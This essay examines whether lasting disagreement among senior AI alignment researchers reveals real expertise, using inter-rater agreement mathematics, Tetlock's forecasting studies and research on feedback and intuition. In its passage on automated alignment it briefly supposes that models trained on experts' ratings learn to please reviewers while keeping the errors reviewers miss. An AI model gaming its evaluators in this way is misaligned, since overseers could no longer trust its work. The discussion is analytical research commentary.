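# What lasting disagreement among senior AI alignment researchers shows about their expertise

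## The question and the ideas it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. A handful of people took it up around 2000. Today the large AI companies, several universities and a few governments have teams working on it. Some researchers have worked on it for ten or twenty years, and newcomers read their work first. They are the field's senior researchers, meaning people whose views others treat as a reference point, whether or not those views are right.

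These researchers still disagree on basic questions: how suddenly AI will surpass human ability, how hard alignment is, and whether experiments on present-day models help much. In many fields, long training brings specialists closer to agreement. Two structural engineers with twenty years of practice may argue about cost, but seldom about whether a bridge will stand. This has not happened in alignment. In October 2013, the participants in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* were already arguing over whether builders must design an AI system to be safe from the start or can add safety later. Early in 2026, researchers still disagreed widely. The news site Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, described one researcher who had quit a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and others who thought the hardest problem had not been addressed.

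Neither unfamiliarity with the arguments nor differing use of words goes far in explaining why senior alignment researchers disagree. Some AI experts in the wider field may well be unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. But senior alignment researchers know the idea well, and some of them developed it. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, an online catalogue, raises the possibility that some or most of the disputes come from using words differently, but it also notes that many seem to come from differences in intuition. Agreeing on definitions would resolve the verbal part, but much of the disagreement would remain.

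### The people and their three disputes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in AI alignment, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that is among the field's oldest organisations. Nate Soares, his colleague there, shares most of his conclusions and has spent many hours talking with people who do not.

Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helped make ChatGPT possible. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He leads the Alignment Research Center and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) with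 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. The exchange remains the best single summary of their disagreement. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, sided with Christiano on almost every point.

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger also works on alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, works on a formal theory of learning agents. Her views do not fit neatly into either camp, so they are a useful check on any account that includes only two camps.

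Their oldest dispute is about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in capability. Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself as it takes on more of the research that people do now, with no single threshold. The usual labels, "fast" and "slow", can mislead because Christiano never expected takeoff to take long. In 2022 he thought the step from AI with a large impact on the world to a world transformed beyond recognition would more likely take years than decades, and might take months. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that by November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether progress will be gradual enough for people to learn from weaker systems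 what is coming, in time to act on it. Kosoy expects jumps because she thinks present systems lack several key ingredients of human thought. For the same reason, when she reviewed the dispute in late 2023, she expected AI to take longer to arrive than Yudkowsky or Christiano did.

Senior researchers disagree most about how difficult alignment is. In *The Problem*, Soares, Yudkowsky, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the parts of the problem he considers central, and he denies that it comes from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. Leike is much more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) called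 himself more optimistic than he had ever been, while granting that nobody has yet solved the problem for systems smarter than people. Hubinger is in between. He rates most current models as pretty well aligned, but in September 2026 he still put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as Outlook India reported in *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. In 2022, Christiano held that people mostly did not know how hard the problem was. He has since grown more alarmed, and in his 2026 lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he put the risk of an AI takeover close to 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

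The remaining dispute is about prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will come from methods like today's and so studies and improves present-day models. Christiano thinks such work can teach a great deal, because researchers can build small versions of the failures they fear and see what fixes them. Yudkowsky thinks that lessons from systems too weak to be dangerous will not carry over to systems strong enough to be. He does not expect theoretical work to solve the problem either, and would have humanity stop and make people more intelligent first. Soares gives a reason for the same doubt, which is that a system's capabilities may at some point start to generalise much further than its alignment does, and this may break the good behaviour that earlier work had secured. Specialists outside this small group also disagree about what to work on. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists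 to rate research areas in AI reliability and security, and their ratings varied most for work on building safety mechanisms and less for work on evaluating risks.

A disagreement about what good work looks like underlies all of this. A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members do not yet share standards for what counts as a good question, method or result. Yudkowsky presented his 2022 list as a document that nobody else in the field could have written, and took that as a sign that others were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano replied that the list mostly collected older points and reflected its author's own interests, and that he saw more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere. Physicists rarely disagree this much about whether a piece of work counts as progress.

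### Standing, research skill and accuracy

An expertise gradient exists when judgment becomes more accurate with experience, so that seniors are right more often than juniors on the same questions. The questions must be the same because a senior who takes on harder ones may be wrong more often than a junior and still be the better judge. The gradient can also differ between kinds of question. Experience might help a great deal in guessing whether an experiment will replicate, but not at all in guessing whether a safety method will hold for a system that can outwit the people checking it.

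People often run this kind of accuracy together with two other things, standing in the field and skill at producing research.

Researchers gain standing by founding something, writing what others learned from, or holding an important post. A belief can be more common among people with standing without being true. Samuel Marks leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. In September 2026 he wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or because people who were already worried joined early, stayed and rose. A reputation for good judgment is also a form of standing. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures, called Christiano one of the most calibrated people he had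 met. Wiblin had followed the work for over a decade, so his praise carries more weight than ordinary praise, but it is still an acquaintance's impression rather than a measured score.

People show skill at producing research through methods that work, proofs that hold and experiments that others build on. Christiano indisputably has this skill, but that doesn't mean he can foresee where AI is going. The inventor of a training method may have no special insight into how governments will behave, and Christiano says roughly this of himself. A thin record of finished projects doesn't show that someone's forecasts are bad, either. Christiano granted this to Yudkowsky, who he thought had no track record of technological projects or good day-to-day predictions. He considered that acceptable, but concluded that someone without such a record has to justify their intuitions through predictions or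 careful argument.

A reader wants an expert here to be accurate on open questions, but this is the hardest of the three to observe because the answers aren't known yet. Christiano proposed a test. He argued that if twenty years of experience had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to name predictions on which he would beat people who lack them. If he could name none, others should doubt that those years had improved his intuitions much. The test is fair and applies to Christiano as well, but it only covers questions that resolve soon. A person might predict those poorly and still be right about the distant question.

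### Three explanations and what each predicts

Perhaps senior alignment researchers have no better judgment than junior ones. People learn judgment by making guesses and getting quick, clear feedback, and alignment may supply too little of this on the questions that matter most. Twenty years in the field would then bring fluency, a large stock of arguments and probably confidence, but not better answers. In that case, seniors should disagree about as widely as juniors do, their past forecasts should score no better than those of well-read newcomers, and their opinion of a research proposal should not predict how the research turns out. However, people can also develop judgment without experiments. Christiano points out that a mathematician can have excellent hunches about theorems that come entirely from proving things. So either predictions that came true or arguments that survived criticism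 could support the seniors' judgment, and the case for it would be in difficulty only if both were missing.

Another possibility is that the researchers are experts on different sub-questions. The likelihood of catastrophe depends on how learning algorithms behave as they grow, how research fields make progress, and what companies and states do under pressure, among other things. Nobody has long experience of all of these. Christiano often makes this kind of complaint about Yudkowsky, who he says has no special expertise in how research progresses and knows little about the current state of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If this explanation is right, each researcher should do better than the others on the sub-questions they know best, and no better elsewhere. People who have worked on the same sub-question should largely agree about it. The wide gaps should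 appear on compound questions, and should shrink when the researchers split those questions up and defer to whoever knows each part. If two people who have both spent years on one narrow question still give opposite answers, this explanation does not account for their disagreement.

The last possibility is that the researchers started from different priors and that experience has not settled the matter. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Two people can reason equally well from the same observations and still disagree widely if their priors were far apart and the observations are about as likely whichever of them is right. Leike and Hubinger are a mild example. They have worked at the same company on the same family of models, and Leike commented on the document that Hubinger turned into his essay, *Alignment remains a hard,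 unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger accepts there that current models behave fairly well, and Leike accepts that researchers have so far had to oversee only systems they can still understand. They disagree about how much comfort to take from the good behaviour so far. If differing priors are the main cause, senior researchers should agree about what has already happened and about next year's models, but disagree about systems that nobody has built. Their positions should stay the same through years of argument, then converge fairly quickly once someone observes something that one side's assumptions had all but ruled out.

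All three explanations predict lasting disagreement, so its existence doesn't show which is right. Questions that have since been resolved provide better evidence. If senior researchers were right about those more often than newcomers in every area, there is a gradient in expertise, and differing priors become the likelier cause of the remaining disagreement. If each was right more often than newcomers in only one area, the explanation based on separate sub-questions becomes more likely. If they did no better than newcomers in any area, the case for deferring to them is weak. Different explanations may be right for different disputes.

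The answer matters in practice because AI companies want to hand over alignment research to AI systems. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described his plan to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem. In January 2026 he thought such a system was in sight. One bottleneck he foresaw was research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, which nobody knows how to evaluate reliably. He suggested training models on examples of it. Somebody has to supply those examples, and Anthropic has already helped build *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that scores models by their agreement with experienced safety researchers. If there is a gradient of expertise, a laboratory should use its most senior people's ratings. If expertise lies in sub-questions, it should match each rater to a topic. If the raters differ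 in their priors, the model will learn the assumptions of whichever raters the laboratory chooses, along with their taste. If there is no gradient at all, training on the ratings teaches a model to please experienced people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues regard this as a hazard in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), because the mistakes that survive such training will tend to be the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

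## What agreement between judges reveals about their accuracy

Nobody can yet score senior alignment researchers on the questions they argue about most, because those questions have no known answers, but it is possible to count how often the researchers agree. Anthropologists, psychologists and computer scientists often have several opinions and no answer key, and they have worked out what can be learned about people's accuracy from how often they agree. A lot can be learned if people make their mistakes independently, but alignment researchers probably do not, since many of them learned from one another.

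### Two judges

Suppose two judges answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. The first is right with probability p and the second with probability q. Their errors are independent, which means that a mistake by one on a given question makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the judges agree whenever both are right and also whenever both are wrong. Both are right with probability pq, and both are wrong with probability (1−p)(1−q). The share of questions on which they agree is therefore:

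agreement = pq + (1−p)(1−q)

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) starts from this formula. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the questions (0.81 + 0.01). Two who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% (0.36 + 0.16), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other is guessing, they agree on 50% (0.45 + 0.05).

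An observer who knows only that two people agree about half the time can hardly tell the last two pairs apart, even though one pair contains an excellent judge and the other contains two mediocre ones. Even if the observer knew that one member of a pair was excellent, they could not tell which one from the agreement rate, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged.

Disagreement between two judges limits their average accuracy. Each time they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on half the questions, their average accuracy cannot be higher than 75%, whether or not their errors are independent. One judge could still be right every time, with the other right half the time.

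Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, extends this reasoning to questions with more than two answers. In his example, a human panel and the AI model GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and marked the first as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. The panel called ten ties and GPT-4 called three. Using only totals like these, he shows that no answer key would make both graders more than 46% correct on all three kinds of pair. At least one grader must have done badly on at least one kind of pair, but the totals do not show which grader. Complete agreement would have ruled out nothing, since graders with identical answers could both be entirely right or entirely wrong.

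The same limits apply to Yudkowsky and Christiano. If one says that takeoff will be abrupt and the other says that it will not, at most one of them is right. It doesn't follow that neither has good judgment, but the disagreement also doesn't help a reader who wants to defer to the better judge work out who that is.

### Three judges

With a third judge, it becomes possible to work out how accurate each one is. Write A₁₂ for the rate at which the first and second judges agree, and A₁₃ and A₂₃ for the other two pairs. Rearranging the two-judge formula gives 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and the other pairs follow the same pattern. The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. To isolate the first judge, multiply the equations for the two pairs that include that judge and divide by the equation for the pair that does not:

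(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 62%, and the second and third on 59%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.18 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which don't require knowing the correct answers, give 80% for the second judge and 65% for the third.

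The square root could also be −0.8. Three judges who were right 10%, 20% and 35% of the time would produce exactly the same agreement rates. Choosing between the two answers requires assuming that the judges do better than chance on the whole. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption when it uses the method to combine cheap, error-prone labels into training data for AI models. *StackingNet*, which combines the outputs of several AI models, has the same ambiguity when it estimates their reliability without an answer key. The assumption is safe for most everyday questions, but much less safe for predictions about machines that nobody has built, where a wrong starting picture could lead most of a field to the wrong answer.

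When the assumptions hold, the method works well. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a version for anthropologists, who often question people about their own culture without knowing the right answers. They tested it by giving 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false trivia questions with known answers, then estimating from agreement alone how much each student knew. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with those based on the students' real scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using the answers of only four students, two of them weak, the method recovered the right answer to 37 of the 40 questions.

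Kurvers and colleagues ranked people by how often they agreed with everyone else and by how often they were right. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, and 0.83 or 0.84 for dermatologists judging skin lesions, forecasters predicting political events and people guessing which of two cities was larger. The good judges' answers were more alike than those of the poor judges, who were wrong in many different ways.

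### When judges share their errors

A shared error is a mistake that several judges make because they rely on the same assumption, so they agree without being accurate. In the trivia test, the answers of all 41 students were enough to recover every right answer except one. Most of the students had marked as true a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Asking more students from the same campus would probably not have helped, because most of them would have made the same mistake.

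Shared errors can distort the three-judge method's results more when only some of the judges share them. Suppose two judges from the same school of thought are each right on 60% of the questions but agree with each other on 90%, because they reason from the same assumptions. A third judge, from outside the school, makes mistakes independently of them, is right on 90% of the questions, and agrees with each of them on 58%. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates an accuracy of about 95% for each member of the school and 59% for the outsider. It rates the most accurate judge far below the other two because they made most of their mistakes together.

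*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had AI models read records of AI agents' runs and mark the step at which each run went wrong. The four main judges all picked the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, but the two GPT-6 models among them agreed with each other far more often. The judges fell into two families, one tending to place the mistake early and the other late. The paper concludes that the judges represented two lineages with different biases rather than four independent opinions, and that agreement makes judges look more reliable than they are unless someone measures it across families.

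Alignment also has groups of researchers whose judgments aren't independent. Soares and Yudkowsky are colleagues, so a reader learns little more from their agreement than from either one's opinion alone. Shah's support for Christiano on almost every point also counts for less if both men started from the same assumptions. Agreement between the camps is better evidence, so the 19 points on which Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky deserve more weight than a longer list of points on which Soares and Yudkowsky agree. Christiano and Yudkowsky could still share an error on those 19 points, since both camps grew out of the same small community and have spent years reading each other's work.

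Romney and colleagues use a check that can reveal separate schools of thought. If everyone draws on one body of knowledge, a single competence score for each person should explain nearly the whole table of agreement rates. It did in the trivia test, where the main pattern in the table was five times as strong as the next. Two schools with different assumptions would normally produce a strong second pattern, so an analyst could discover that a field had split without knowing which school was right. The check would not reveal an error shared by the whole field, because the table would look the same as if everyone were well informed.

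The simpler ranking by agreement has a related weakness. Kurvers and colleagues found that it identified the better judges only on cases where the majority was right. The hardest alignment questions may be ones that the majority gets wrong. If so, a researcher who is right about them will seem eccentric until the answer is known.

### What the public debates leave out

An agreement rate also depends on which questions are counted. Two senior researchers might agree on 90 out of 100 questions about alignment but spend years debating the other ten, because they have little reason to write essays about the questions they agree on. Someone who follows only the debates would see them disagree on every question. Their true agreement rate is 90%, which is what two independent judges would reach if each were right about 95% of the time.

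Two independent judges who both do better than chance will agree on more than half of a long list of yes-or-no questions. So if two capable people seem to disagree about everything, either their starting assumptions lead them to opposite answers or someone chose the questions because the two disagree on them. Both are probably true of alignment researchers.

Economists have argued over how to measure agreement in their own profession. A 1996 survey put the same 37 questions to economists and ordinary Americans. The economist Dan Klein pointed out that economists' answers were more spread out than the public's on a third of the questions, and he doubted that the profession had much of a consensus. A 2013 reply on Econlib listed claims that economists of every political leaning accept and other people habitually deny, such as that rent control causes housing shortages. Both points can be true,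 because economists can share a good deal of knowledge and still be divided on many questions. Neither writer could have made his case from economists' public quarrels alone. The survey was useful because it covered more than the profession's usual disputes and included people without training in economics.

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, which would make an agreement rate of 41%. But it can't substitute for such a survey, because Christiano chose the items himself in answer to a document full of contested claims. A fair measurement would fix the questions in advance and include uncontroversial ones. Researchers have begun to do this for AI safety proposals by having several people rate the same proposals independently.

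Selection makes the researchers' constant arguing weaker evidence that they know nothing. But the disputes can still be important, since agreement on 90 questions is not much comfort if one of the ten contested ones is whether advanced AI will kill everyone.

### Why a test for a gradient needs juniors

Lasting disagreement among senior researchers does not prove that experience fails to improve judgment in this field, because seniors can disagree equally often whether or not they are more accurate than juniors. Suppose seniors are right 75% of the time on a set of hard yes-or-no questions, a substantial advantage over juniors, who are right 60% of the time. If errors are independent, two seniors will disagree on 37.5% of the questions and two juniors on 48%. If juniors were also right 75% of the time, two seniors would still disagree on 37.5% of the questions, but the rate for two juniors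 would fall to 37.5%.

Testing whether experience makes researchers more accurate requires putting the same questions to juniors and seniors. Even then, the comparison can mislead if it uses agreement to measure accuracy. Juniors who have just taken the same introductory course may agree with one another more than seniors who have each spent ten years on a different theory. The comparison would then hide any improvement in accuracy with experience, or make experience seem harmful.

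Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, family doctors with different amounts of experience diagnosed the same written cases, for which the correct diagnoses were known. More years in practice did not make the doctors more accurate, as the estimated effect was very slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the doctors had ten years of experience or less, so the result is weak evidence about very long careers. But this kind of test measures accuracy directly, which watching senior doctors argue cannot do. The closest equivalent in alignment is a forecast that both senior and junior researchers made and whose outcome is now known.

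### Agreement and consistency as marks of expertise

Psychologists have long debated whether experts in the same field have to agree. In 1974 Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise. The idea is intuitive because two people who both know the answer will give the same one, so when specialists disagree, some of them must lack the knowledge they are supposed to have.

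Kurvers and colleagues explain that Einhorn also distinguished agreement in fact, where people reach the same verdict, from agreement in principle, where they use the same information and weigh it in the same way. Kosoy and Yudkowsky both expect sudden jumps in AI capability, so they agree in fact on that question. But Kosoy expects them because she thinks present systems lack key ingredients, which also led her to expect AI later than he did, so they seem to agree only partly in principle. This difference is useful to a reader because two people who reach the same conclusion by different routes are less likely to share an error.

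James Shanteau, a psychologist who studied experts in many professions, was less troubled by disagreement. He observed in *What Does It Mean When Experts Disagree?* that decision researchers often seem perplexed by it, although earlier writers had regarded it as necessary. He compared professions by the correlation between different experts' judgments of the same cases, where 1 means the judgments rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.40 for stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, and between 0.68 and 0.76 in three studies of auditors. He thought such differences between professions had much to do with the task, including whether it gives the expert useful feedback.

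Among auditors, agreement also rose with experience. One of Shanteau's students found average correlations of 0.66 among accounting students, 0.76 among mid-level auditors and 0.83 among partners. A gradient in expertise would produce this pattern, but so would training auditors to follow common rules, whether or not the rules were good. Alignment is still pre-paradigmatic and has few common rules, so its senior researchers could disagree more than auditors do without being worse judges of their own subject.

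High agreement can also come from experts looking at the same evidence. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 among sports forecasters, 0.82 to 0.96 among economic modellers and 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors. Sports forecasters probably agree more than doctors because they use the same few statistics, many of which are correlated with each other, rather than because they understand their subject better.

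*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against using agreement to judge accuracy. It compared expert panels' estimates with what later happened and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Kurvers and colleagues did find strong correlations between agreement and accuracy, but they compared people who had answered many similar yes-or-no questions, most of which the majority got right. Cooke's experts estimated quantities and gave ranges for them, and a few of their errors were enormous. An alignment researcher estimating the probability of human extinction is probably more like Cooke's experts than like a dermatologist sorting photographs.

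Weiss and Shanteau suggested a way to assess judges without comparing them with one another. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* they argue that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must treat similar cases alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio combines the two:

ratio = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on the same case

The ratio can be calculated only if a judge assesses each case at least twice. Suppose a researcher gives three safety plans scores out of ten, then scores them again a month later without looking at the first results. The first plan gets 1 and 3, the second 4 and 6, and the third 7 and 9. Variation, measured by the mean square, is 18 between the plans and 2 between repeated scores for the same plan, so the ratio is 9. A colleague gives the same plans 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. This colleague hardly separates the plans and scores each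 one four points higher the second time, so the ratio is only 0.25.

A judge can be consistently wrong. A third researcher who gives the first plan 7 and 9, the second 4 and 6, and the third 1 and 3 also gets a ratio of 9, but ranks the plans in the opposite order from the first researcher. They cannot both be right about which plan is best, and the ratio does not show which of them, if either, is right. Weiss and Shanteau accepted this limit and offered the index as only a partial definition of expertise. The limit is serious in alignment because researchers who have defended the same position for many years would probably score well whether or not the position is correct.

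The ratio is more useful for finding bad judges. If a senior researcher's ratings of the same proposals changed a lot from one month to the next, part of that person's disagreement with colleagues would be noise. Some of the disagreement between the two families of AI judges that looked for agents' mistakes was also noise, because GPT-5.5 and o3 usually didn't give the same answer when asked three times, while the GPT-6 models usually did.

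It is less clear whether the ratio detects the benefit of experience. Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in the same weather scenarios. But the three groups' scores on the ratio did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps flying does little to improve this kind of judgment, or perhaps the ratio misses the improvement. To find out which, researchers would need to know how dangerous the scenarios really were.

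## Whether alignment research gives the feedback from which judgment is learned

The best argument that experience has not improved alignment researchers' judgment is that people learn judgment from feedback, and these researchers have had almost none on the questions that matter most. Similarly, years of flying may do little for a pilot's judgment of bad weather, because most risky flights end safely and a safe landing does not show whether the decision to take off was sound or lucky. The argument would still apply if alignment researchers all agreed.

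### When experience improves judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had found opposing evidence about how far intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In the Israeli army he assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain. Klein had studied the commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, with good results.

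In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein reported that they mostly agreed about when expert intuition can be trusted. They describe skilled intuition as recognizing a familiar cue and recalling the answer from memory. Learning such cues requires an environment where they reliably go with certain outcomes, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The infection had early signs, and nurses could soon see from the baby's condition whether they had been right. A stock trader has no such signs to learn from, because the price already reflects whatever the public knows.

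An environment can have regular patterns and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but comes out ahead over thousands. So the uncertainty of AI's future doesn't by itself show that nobody can judge it skillfully. But nobody has made many such judgments and seen how they turned out.

How confident people are does not show whether they have learned good judgment. Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Someone who has spent fifteen years fitting arguments about AI into a coherent picture would probably feel sure of it whether or not it was correct. Reputation can be a better guide, but only where colleagues can see results. Fire officers know how far a fire spread under one commander and can guess how another would have done. Alignment researchers have no track records on superintelligence to compare.

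Shanteau, the psychologist who compared agreement across professions, also compared their performance. He found that livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and mathematicians performed well, while experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced the difference to the work itself. Experts do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, when the thing stays the same while they study it, and when similar problems come up repeatedly. They also do better when they can break a problem into parts and find out afterwards whether they were right. The question of whether a superintelligent AI would be safe has almost none of these features. It concerns the behaviour of systems that change every few months, and the first superintelligent one will be built only once.

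Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions whose experts perform well and among those whose experts perform poorly. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think most professions have it. Whether alignment researchers have learned from experience is therefore a separate question for each of their tasks.

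People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth told the story of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and predicted typhoid, and he was invariably right because he was infecting them. Hogarth called a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing.

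*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns with the setting where they use what they learned. Suppose a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the company also gives everyone it hires an excellent mentor, the test will seem to work better than it does. Hiring more people in the same way would not correct either problem, because the two settings differ systematically. The same problem arises when people predict beyond the range of what they have observed.

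### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expertise in a field with slow and ambiguous feedback. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years and asked them for predictions inside and outside their own fields. A typical question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, counted about 28,000 predictions. On average the experts did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models did better than all of them.

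Kahneman and Klein summarise the study a little too harshly when they say that the experts did no better at long-range forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, explains that the "dilettantes" who matched the experts were professionals from other specialities. The experts did beat university undergraduates. Knowledge helped at first but soon stopped helping, which Gardner and Tetlock think happens at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively. They think doctorates and professorships add very little after that.

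If alignment is similar, a senior researcher should do better than a student who has just heard of the subject, but no better than a machine-learning engineer who has read the main arguments on each side. Knowing more would help only up to a point, and most people in the field would already have reached it.

How the experts thought mattered more than their credentials. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs explained most things with one big idea and made confident predictions, while those he called foxes drew on many ideas and often qualified what they said. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in what happened, and the worst hedgehogs' predictions less than 7%. Foxes did better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs did worse, so specialising seems to have harmed hedgehogs' judgment.

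Tetlock's figures on how experts changed their minds suggest why. He compared each change with the amount that probability theory required. Hedgehogs made 80% of the required change after a correct forecast, but only 19% after a wrong one. The figures for foxes were 60% and 59%. Suppose a correct forecast should raise an expert's confidence in a theory by ten percentage points, and a wrong one should lower it by ten. After one of each, the expert's confidence should be unchanged, but a hedgehog's would rise by 6.1 points and a fox's by only 0.1. A hedgehog who is right half the time therefore grows surer of a theory with more feedback, even though the theory deserves no extra confidence.

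Christiano conceded many of Yudkowsky's points and often gives probabilities, so he sounds more like a fox than Yudkowsky does. This is only a modest reason to lean towards Christiano's forecasts, because even the foxes did not beat random guessing by much. Tetlock also found that forecasters who were prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. This may also apply to researchers who are famous within their field, because although that fame differs from fame on television, a bold and memorable thesis probably helps people gain either.

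The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions the experts would have considered too easy, and so had tested them only where they were likely to struggle. This selection could hide a good deal of expertise on settled questions, and public debates about alignment could do the same. But Caplan's objection does not support researchers' judgment on takeoff or the difficulty of alignment, which are the kind of contested question that Tetlock asked.

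Despite the poor results overall, some people forecast political events better than others, which counts against Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that long-range political forecasting is impossible. Foxes were better than hedgehogs at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*), and people who did well on short-range forecasts also did well on long-range ones. If political events had no regular patterns, there would have been nothing for these people to be good at. Tetlock later said in an interview that forecasting research for the US intelligence community had shown that talent can be spotted and cultivated (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). So people can develop some skill even in a difficult field, but many years as a specialist are not a reliable way to get it. Weather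 forecasters, who make explicit predictions and soon learn how they turned out, are among the best-calibrated professionals.

### Four tasks in alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones, a distinction they credit to Leike. People can verify success on a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment is systematically wrong, because even a consensus of reviewers can then be mistaken.

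Nobody seems to have measured how long alignment researchers wait for feedback, so the delays below are estimates based on how the work is usually done.

| Task | Usual delay | Clarity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Minutes to days | High, although some bugs go unnoticed |
| Predicting an experiment's result | Hours to weeks | High if the researcher wrote the prediction down |
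| Choosing a project | Months to years | Low, because the rejected projects have no results |
| Judging whether a method will work on systems smarter than people | Years, and perhaps too late | None yet, only indirect evidence from weaker systems |

Coding is the easiest part of alignment research to learn from feedback, because it's usually clear whether code works, the same problems recur, and a programmer makes enough mistakes in a year to learn from them. Experience almost certainly improves coding, though a senior researcher who has moved into management may have fallen behind a junior who programs every day.

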